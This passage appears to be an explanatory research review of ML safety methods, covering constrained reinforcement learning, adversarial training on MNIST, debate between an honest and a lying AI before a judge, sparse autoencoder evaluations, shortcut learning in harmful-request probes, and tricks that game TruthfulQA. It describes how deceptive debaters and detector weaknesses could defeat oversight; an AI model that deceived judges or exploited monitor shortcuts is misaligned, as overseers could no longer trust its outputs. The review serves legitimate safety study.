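and the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proposed a more sophisticated method, known as CPO, which works out a suitable penalty from scratch at every update. The aim was to keep the agent within the limit throughout training, where a Lagrangian method promises this only once training has settled. The paper compared CPO with a method of the Lagrangian type on two kinds of task. In one, the agent earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe region. In the other, it collects green apples and avoids red bombs.

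OpenAI released *Safety Gym* two years later, in 2019. In it, simulated robots push boxes, press buttons and drive to goals among hazards. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe path. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran CPO and two Lagrangian methods on all 18 of its constrained environments. The Lagrangian methods added the penalty to PPO and to TRPO, an older algorithm that CPO builds on. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. In the table, a value of 1 equals the result for PPO without any constraint.

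| Method | Reward, all 18 environments | Excess over the limit, all 18 | Reward, four-legged robot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The simple penalty kept the robots close to the limit and CPO did not. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, who had led the 2017 paper, noted that this contradicts its result. They attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments are harder than those used to test it before. The circle task was probably easy because it has one fixed boundary, so the agent only needs to learn one safe route.

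However, the Lagrangian methods did not win outright. On the four-legged robot they earned almost no reward, and a robot that does nothing can easily stay within a safety limit, so readers need the reward column to tell safe performance from inaction. On the simplest robot the penalty worked properly, and TRPO with the penalty earned 0.57 of PPO's reward at almost no excess cost. The comparison also has weaknesses, because Ray and colleagues tuned the methods by hand, ran each only three times per environment, and left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 paper had used with CPO.

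Researchers have kept building on both the benchmark and the penalty. *GUARD* (2023) extends Safety Gym, and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses primal-dual methods, which include the Lagrangian penalty. But *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark comparisons measure only the finished agent's reward and cost. In such a comparison, an agent that crashed thousands of times while learning can look as safe as one that never crashed. Ray and colleagues had recommended also reporting the average cost over all of training.

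### Digits that are nearly black and white

An image classifier can mislabel a picture when someone changes it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images altered by a simulated attacker. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reported that this made networks "very robust" on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the usual test, the attacker can change the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

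That sounds like a generous allowance, but MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1. Suppose a program first rounds each pixel to 0 if it is below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. A black pixel that the attacker raises to 0.3 goes back to 0, and a white pixel lowered to 0.7 goes back to 1. In general, if the attacker can change a pixel of brightness $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, rounding removes the change completely whenever

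$$|x - 0.5| > \varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this covers every pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8. Only the grey pixels in between, mostly at the edges of pen strokes, remain open to attack.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used this rounding as a baseline in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. Under attack at the standard allowance of 0.3, an ordinary network got 0% of the digits right. The same kind of network with rounding, and no adversarial training, got 64%, and the adversarially trained network got 88%. Schott and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was "not much better" than rounding. The typical change needed to fool each network supports this, since it was 0.34 for both. But the 24-point gap in accuracy shows that adversarial training did help, though much less than the jump from 0% to 88% suggests.

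The adversarially trained network was also weak against other attacks. When the attacker could change only 12 pixels, but by any amount, it got 0% right, compared with 19% for the ordinary network and 38% for the one with rounding. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that rounding can fail too. An attacker can alter a digit until people read it as a different one, while the rounded image stays exactly the same. Because the classifier is robust to this change, it confidently gives the old answer, which is now wrong.

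Photographs have many intermediate shades, so rounding would destroy much of the picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the 2017 paper reported worse results than on MNIST. Accuracy has improved slowly since then. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 models whose accuracy under attack ranges from 43% (a 2020 model) to 71% (a 2023 model). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model as first on the same leaderboard, so the record is somewhat higher. These scores are for an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, which is a tenth of the limit used on MNIST.

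MNIST also gave little sign that making a model robust can lower its accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training reduced that accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) classify 82% to 94% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with more than 99% for an ordinary model. Part of the difference comes from network design, but the robust models are still substantially less accurate when the designs match.

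Adversarial training also worked on photographs, unlike most defences of the period, but it did not give the same level of protection there. The defence that Schott and colleagues proposed as a replacement also did worse on photographs. It models what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. It classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 54% of unaltered images in a preliminary trial on CIFAR-10.

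### Debates about pixels and stories

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge, so that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, including finding the best move in many board games.

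In their MNIST experiment, the judge was a network trained to recognise a digit from six random non-black pixels, which it did 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge then chose between the two claims. The honest debater played a separate game against each of the nine possible false claims, and an image counted as a success only if the honest debater won all nine games. This happened on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

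The liar had to choose a lie in advance and stick to it. When any wrong answer from the judge counted as a win for the liar, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Much of the gain therefore came from making the liar commit to one lie.

Random pixels are also a fairly weak baseline, because in a debate an honest player who has seen the image chooses half the pixels. Comparing debate with a single adviser who chose the pixels, sometimes honestly and sometimes not, would have been a better test of whether the opponent matters.

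The game was easy for the honest debater mainly because debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not fake them. It was also so short that the debaters didn't need training. Instead, a search program with full access to the judge tried 10,000 continuations before each move. Real arguments can run much longer, and their premises are often in dispute.

In follow-up work at OpenAI in 2020, people debated counterintuitive physics questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that the dishonest side could build a long, complicated argument that the honest side was unable to rebut simply. In the digit-image debates, each side revealed only three pixels, which left no room for such an argument.

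Later experiments used questions about short stories. In 2022, researchers gave judges a brief look at the story, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge could not read the story at all, while the debaters could quote from it, and debate helped. The 2023 paper attributes the difference to this wider gap in knowledge, to longer debates and to the judge's freedom to ask questions. In the 2024 paper, researchers trained language models to debate by playing against themselves, which made judges more accurate.

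The pixel result held up only in a fairly specific setting. Debate can help a judge who cannot see the evidence if the debaters can see it and can show the judge pieces that the judge has reason to trust. Quotations serve this purpose in the story experiments, as pixels did in the MNIST game. The story experiments therefore keep the property that made the MNIST game easy, and they give little reason to expect the honest debater to win when the dispute is about a long chain of reasoning, as it was in the physics debates.

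## Do sparse autoencoders beat simple or random alternatives?

Researchers don't have correct labels for a language model's features, as they do for digit images, so they have mostly judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how accurately the SAEs rebuild activations and whether people can understand their features. In 2025 several teams compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the SAEs usually did worse. In 2026 another team found that SAEs with partly random components score almost as well as ordinary ones on several of the usual tests.

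### What an SAE does

The part of an SAE that rebuilds activations $h$ from feature strengths $z$ is called the decoder. Before it comes an encoder, which computes those strengths:

$$z = \sigma(Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c .$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $D$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$. The function $\sigma$ sets inactive entries to zero, and the main designs differ in how it does so. The original design zeroes negative entries and relies on a penalty in the training loss to keep most entries from being positive. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each input. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU zeroes entries below a threshold it learns separately for each feature.

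A feature's row of $W$ determines which inputs activate it, so researchers can detect a concept in a text by measuring how strongly the feature activates. They can also steer the model by adding the feature's direction, its column of $D$, to the activations while the model generates text.

SAEs have many more features than the activations have dimensions, often 32 times as many. This follows from the superposition hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at once.

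Early results were encouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the first SAEs on small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and that researchers soon scaled the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Practical successes were rarer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists three from 2024, each a detailed study of a single example. SAEs had helped remove a bias from a classifier, identify misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code).

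The bias result has since become somewhat less convincing. The classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies and partly relied on gender, so the researchers picked out the gender-related features and switched them off. Later, deleting gendered words from the biographies turned out to work well too. Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the SAE result, concluded that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. Marks still thinks the approach has promise, because it needs no examples labelled by gender.

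### Prompts, word counts and 500 concepts

In January 2025, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provided the first large comparison, testing SAEs and about a dozen other methods on two of Google's Gemma models. For each of two layers in each model, the researchers took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published labels of SAE features. Another language model then wrote passages that did or did not express each concept.

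In the detection task, a method had to pick out the passages that expressed the concept. The score is the chance that the method rates a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering task, the method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

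| Method | Detection (maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

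Prompting steered best. SAEs were far behind, but so were nearly all other methods that alter activations. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered even worse than the SAE.

Detection was easy, since a word counter scored 0.914 without using the model's internals. Wu and colleagues explain that the counter exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence for any method, but a score of 0.695 is a real failure.

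The failure may be due more to the labels than to the features. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917. So the SAE often had a feature that tracked the concept, but the published label was attached to a different one. A language model writes these labels, and they tend to describe individual words rather than broader ideas. Choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering, though.

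### 113 datasets and a stronger baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAEs should have an advantage. They reasoned that a probe with only a few meaningful features to choose from should be less likely to learn a false pattern from poor training data. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes and compared it with five standard kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, trained on the raw activations.

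The comparison tests whether someone who tries several methods on validation data and keeps the best one does better on new data when SAE probes are among the options. With plenty of balanced data, this person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average than without that option. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting.

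Validation data can't be relied on when the labels are wrong or the new data come from a different source, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression under those conditions. The SAE probe did no better with up to half the labels flipped and was often worse on out-of-distribution data. When the task was to detect mentions of a living room, a single SAE feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French. The feature responded to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

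These results conflicted with a 2024 Anthropic study in which SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE advantage on 2.2% of their datasets, so Anthropic's dataset may have been one of the few that favour SAE probes.

The choice of baseline may also have mattered. Anthropic's SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat probes that read only the last token (roughly, the last word) 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% when they compared SAE probes with an ordinary probe that could also draw on the whole text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes a recurring pattern in which the team was "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and the advantage disappeared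 once they had worked hard enough on the baseline.

SAEs did have one clear success. A single feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and it often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three large language models rejected a quarter of those labels. On the sentences whose labels were rejected, the SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, although logistic regression also helped reveal that the labels were wrong.

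### A test that SAEs could not win

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They expected a probe on a few SAE features to generalise well because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns.

They trained the probes on harmful requests from one collection and harmless instructions from another, with jailbreak wording added to some of the harmful requests. The out-of-distribution test used collections and jailbreaks the probes had not seen. It also included harmless tasks about harmful text, such as finding synonyms for the main words in a dangerous request.

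An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data and handled new questions from the same sources, but it did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution test. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

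The linear probe's score left no room for improvement, so the SAEs could at best tie with it, and the test does not show how they would compare on a harder detection problem. It did expose a weakness in the SAEs, which is that some of the relevant information was missing from the SAE's output. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower out of distribution than one on the originals.

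The SAEs also revealed a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have done well by looking for punctuation. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which presumably made the competing linear probe more robust too.

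The DeepMind team lowered the priority of SAE research, partly because of this test. Other groups had also found similar failures in steering and in removing dangerous knowledge from models, and the few successes against proper baselines seemed to involve niche or contrived tasks.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Practical tasks test SAEs indirectly, while synthetic data with known features allow a direct test. SAEs had passed such tests before, but Korznikov and colleagues point out that those tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions. Real SAEs have 32 to 256 times as many features as dimensions. When more features share a space, they overlap more, and more combinations of them add up to nearly the same point.

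Korznikov and colleagues therefore used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction $f_i$, and each artificial activation is

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i f_i ,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average 20 features are present. The researchers gave every SAE the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active, which nobody could do with a real model.

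The measure of reconstruction is explained variance, the share of variation in $h$ that the SAE reproduces. A true feature counts as recovered if a decoder column points in nearly the same direction. The test covered four SAE designs, including Matryoshka, which organises features into nested groups.

| Design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some common and some rare |
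|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 but explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as researchers see in practice, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the most common features.

A short calculation shows how an SAE can miss most features and still rebuild the activations fairly well. The frequencies in the second setting are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten. The most common fraction $q$ of features therefore accounts for a share of about

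$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all occurrences. For $q = 0.08$ this is 55%. An SAE that learns only those features already has more than half of what it needs, and the rarest features contribute almost nothing to the score. For safety this is an unfortunate bias, since a concept such as deceiving the user may well be rare in ordinary text.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK achieved near-perfect recovery because its strict limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the toy environment was also unusually easy. TopK's recovery rate fell by more than half when the features differed in frequency, so the original 99.9% is a weak defence of SAEs.

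The experiment is artificial in other ways, such as having features that occur independently of one another, which is unlikely in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on the correlated synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, and TopK again came first. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. Those other designs still explained 77% to 84% of the variance. The number of features in a real language model is unknown, so the figure of 32 per dimension, which comes from the SAEs people train, may not hold for the models themselves.

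### SAEs with random parts

Researchers can also test a method by destroying what it is supposed to have learned and checking whether its score drops. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) did this for methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. The researchers replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, and some of the methods still highlighted much the same pixels, so those highlights could not have explained what the classifier had learned.

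In 2025, Heap and colleagues fitted SAEs to untrained language models with random weights and found features there too. This is probably because text itself has structure. Even an untrained network produces different activations for "dog" and "court", so an SAE feature can respond consistently to one of them.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They built three versions:

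- With a frozen decoder, every feature has a random direction that never changes.
- With a frozen encoder, random numbers largely determine which inputs activate each feature, and training can adjust only the threshold.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.)

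They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, mainly using a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B. Besides measuring explained variance, they ran three common tests. For interpretability, a language model describes a feature, and a second one uses the description to predict which passages activate it. For sparse probing, a classifier uses the single best feature to recognise a property of the text, such as its topic or programming language. For causal editing, the researchers change the features of a word such as "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still gives French as its language.

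The best frozen versions scored close to the ordinary SAE: 0.87 compared with 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 with 0.72 on causal editing. However, the best version differed between tests, and none of the three frozen versions came close on every test. The following scores are for the BatchTopK design.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
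|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder scored best on interpretability and causal editing, but its directions are only partly random. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction at the limit consists of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that training can set freely. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves considerable room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching any given true feature, but it can still align substantially with one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the free part to about 0.31, most of the performance remained. Causal editing fell only to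 0.68 and sparse probing to 0.64.

Some causal editing scores also look better than they are, because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, and doing nothing fails completely at the first and succeeds completely at the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore barely better than doing nothing, while the ordinary SAE's 0.72 is a clear improvement. On Llama-3-8B, though, a working SAE scored only slightly better than a broken one. An ordinary JumpReLU SAE scored 0.53, and one frozen version that had failed entirely, with an explained variance of zero, scored 0.49.

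Across models, layers and designs, ordinary SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training therefore helps, but the gains on the practical tests are often small. A good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, because an SAE with random directions might have scored nearly as well. Random directions can do well on sparse probing because an SAE with 73,728 features will probably have some that correlate with any given topic by chance.

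Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three frozen versions alongside it and report the gap on each test.

### Choosing better features

In *Steering LLMs?*, the most direct reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that SAEs steer badly on that benchmark largely because of the published labels. They relabelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They also required at least 50 posts per tag and a sign that the feature affects the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. They tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

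On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. This also held on a layer not used to develop the method. When Jørgensen and Hansen used 100 random features with their published labels, the results were about as poor as in AxBench, which suggests that selection and labelling made much of the difference.

However, the LoRA score can't be compared directly with the new SAE scores, because it comes from AxBench's concepts and they come from forum tags. The tags were probably easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them, and it still beat the SAEs. Keeping the 50 best matches also means that the results show how well an SAE can steer towards concepts that suit it, rather than towards a concept that a user needs.

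Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can be an unfair baseline, since developers train chatbots to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants a model to talk about baseball, for whom prompting works better. The unfairness matters more when testing whether a feature represents baseball, because successfully editing the feature is evidence that it does, even if a prompt would have had a stronger effect.

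Training SAEs on a single domain may also help. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that SAEs trained on all kinds of text use their limited number of features for common, generic patterns. They trained SAEs on medical text alone and report better reconstruction and more specific features. Because random versions can perform almost as well as ordinary ones, it would be useful to compare these SAEs with the frozen baselines.

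### Understanding a model and beating a baseline

Some researchers object to judging SAEs by practical tasks at all. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, partly because such understanding makes it easier to find out what is going on. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, compares understanding and intervention to two scoreboards. A method can improve a safety metric without showing how the model works, or reveal real structure without beating a simple baseline. The post warns that if researchers keep both scoreboards, work will continue or stop based on the safety metric.

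DeepMind's team disagrees. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to design new methods only once baselines have failed. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on Claude's awareness of being tested, where simply adding a direction to the activations worked better than complex methods.

Marks makes a narrower objection that seems right, which is that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give better probes. The DeepMind test assumes that a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few understandable concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Smith and colleagues concede much of this. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case a perfect SAE would have lost too. Or the concepts may be there, but the SAE failed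 to learn them. The result is consistent with both explanations.

If an SAE loses to a simpler tool on a task, the result therefore refutes the claim that this SAE does that task better. It is weaker evidence about whether the SAE's features are real, and it does not show that better SAEs would also lose.

But defending SAEs as tools for understanding does not answer the other experiments. The synthetic test directly measures whether SAEs recover the features behind the data, and most designs failed to recover them. The frozen baselines weaken the main evidence that SAEs provide understanding, which is that people and language models can describe their features. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding standard. They agree that a recipe can work without explaining anything, but argue that a real theory must also predict something, such as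 how a model will turn out before its training ends. They also point out that SAEs with different random starting points can learn different features from the same model, which makes it harder to defend the claim that one SAE's features are the model's own concepts.

The case for SAEs is stronger in discovery, because they can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for, such as the question marks in DeepMind's data. This is also why researchers use SAEs to audit models for hidden behaviour. But simple methods can also find such patterns. In a dataset of human and AI writing, an SAE feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have reached the same conclusion without the SAE. However, the probe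 gives only one overall pattern, while an SAE can separate several.

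## When do safety detectors learn shortcuts in the test data?

A detector learns a shortcut when an irrelevant difference separates the two classes in its training data and is easier to learn than the property it is meant to detect. In safety datasets, the harmful and harmless examples often come from separate lists, which also differ in length, punctuation and phrasing. Test examples held back from the same lists differ in the same ways, so the test score doesn't show whether the detector relies on these differences.

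If a detector responds only to the format of a request, its accuracy equals the share of test items on which format and label agree. That share can be close to 100% on questions from the original lists, but close to zero, far worse than guessing, on a new list of harmful requests written in the format of the old harmless ones.

### Harmful requests and a recipe for bread

Wang, Wei and colleagues trained each of their probes on harmless instructions from a public collection called Alpaca and on one of two lists of harmful questions. They then tested the probes on two unseen harmful collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and an unseen harmless one, Dolly. Across seven language models, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the unseen harmful requests, and using larger models did not consistently improve the results.

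A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with harmful questions from BeaverTailsEval, was right on 99.5% of held-back questions from its own lists. However, it caught only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. It also flagged 14% of the harmless Dolly prompts, so it was still more likely to flag a harmful request than a harmless one. A probe on Gemma-3-27B, trained with the other list of harmful questions, flagged about 10% of the Dolly prompts and nothing in HarmBench, so it was more likely to flag a Dolly prompt than a HarmBench request.

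The likely reason is that the harmful training examples were mostly questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of instructions, so the grammatical form of a new harmful request suggested the wrong label.

Poor results on new data can have other causes, so Wang and colleagues also changed the meaning of the requests while keeping their form. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A good detector should not flag these rewrites. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B, now trained with AdvBench, scored 99.5% on the original data but flagged 79.4% of the rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites without making them harmful, the probe flagged only 4.0%. Across all models and datasets, probes flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites that kept the original form.

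The experiment does not completely separate phrasing from vocabulary, because GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words. An OpenAI model wrote most of Alpaca, so the probes may also have passed the rephrased versions because GPT-4o's text resembles the harmless training examples. Relying on that resemblance would also be a shortcut. Vocabulary misled the probes too, since they flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

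Probes on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to process the text, already scored 94% to 98% on their own data. Like the word counter's results, these scores show that the task required little understanding. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could evidently tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes had not learned to do so from those training lists. The probes' failure is therefore not evidence that activations lack information about harm.

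### Truth tests that work without the questions

Shortcuts can also make a model look honest. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions on subjects people often have false beliefs about. Its original multiple-choice version put one right answer among several wrong ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that two test-taking tricks were enough to answer most of the questions correctly without seeing them.

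One trick is to eliminate options that mean the same thing, since only one option can be right. For example, a question about the real meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" had both smoking weed and smoking marijuana as options, so both had to be wrong. The other trick is to pick the odd one out, because the wrong options were often variations on a single misconception. On a sample of 256 questions, the odd one out was right 73% of the time. Random guessing scored 22%, and GPT-4 had scored 60% when it came out. Turner and Kurzeja calculated that combining the tricks could reach 79.6%. Their working version, which used a language model to compare the options without seeing the question, reached about 67%.

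This does not prove that earlier models had used the tricks. TruthfulQA's creators released a new version with one right and one wrong answer per question, and nearly all the models they tried did better on it. They took this as a sign that the extra options had not been giving the answer away. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because having only two options also raises the score from guessing to 50%. However, scores on the two versions were closely correlated, so the tricks probably had little effect on how the models ranked.

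The new version has its own shortcuts. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) described each answer with six numbers, such as its word count, amount of hedging and number of negations. A standard classifier using only these numbers identified the right answers 68.9% of the time. The negation count mattered most, and without it the figure fell to 62.5%. Part of this is unavoidable in a test about misconceptions, because the true answer to "Can you do this magical thing?" is usually "No".

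In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a small language model trained to choose between the answers without seeing the question scored 83% on the same version. This score is higher but is a less clear sign of a shortcut, because a language model may be able to recognize a false answer from knowledge of the world, which the six numbers don't contain. The language model is therefore not a trivial baseline, since it can do the intended task in another way. The 2025 paper proposes dropping the options and having the tested model write its own answer, which another model compares with the reference.

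Flaws like these can spread from one benchmark to another. In HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise made-up answers, made-up answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones average 2.3. Given one of each, the six-number classifier ranks them correctly about 97% of the time. Of the 14,900 test examples in a later benchmark, HaluBench, 10,000 come unchanged from HaluEval. Namjoo and colleagues found that the classifier did just as well on those.

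They also offer a repair procedure that repeatedly removes the pair of answers that most strengthens the pattern, refits the classifier and stops when the classifier does little better than chance. This left 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs. The cleaned set guards against shortcuts based on these six features, but someone who tests other features may still find one.

### Describing activations without seeing them

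Some newer methods are designed to give more than a yes-or-no verdict. They feed the activations of one language model, the target, into a second model, which answers questions about them in plain English. This could in principle reveal information that the target encodes but leaves out of its output. But the second model also learned a great deal in its own training, so its answers may come from there instead of from the activations.

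*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined a standard test of these methods. The target reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the second model has to name the country's currency from the activations. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the second model the original text and the question, without the activations. With Llama 3, this baseline averaged 0.64 over six kinds of fact. LIT, which trains the second model to read activations, also scored 0.64, and Patchscopes, which needs no such training, scored 0.38. With Ministral, the baseline beat both methods.

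An activation reader could pass this test by recovering the input text and answering from general knowledge. To check whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then asked an ordinary language model the questions, showing it only the reconstructed text. The language model did about as well as LIT on most kinds of fact.

A better test needs facts that only the target knows. Li and colleagues therefore trained the target on three versions of biographies of invented people. They matched each person's attributes to the stereotype suggested by the name in the first version, shuffled the attributes among the people in the second, and made up the attributes themselves in the third. The table gives the accuracy for a person's country of origin.

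| Facts taught to the target | Question only, no activations | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the stereotype of the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled among people | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's score drops to almost nothing when the name no longer suggests the answer, so testing it only on the stereotyped version would overstate how well it works. When the second model was given activations from a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the old stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned.

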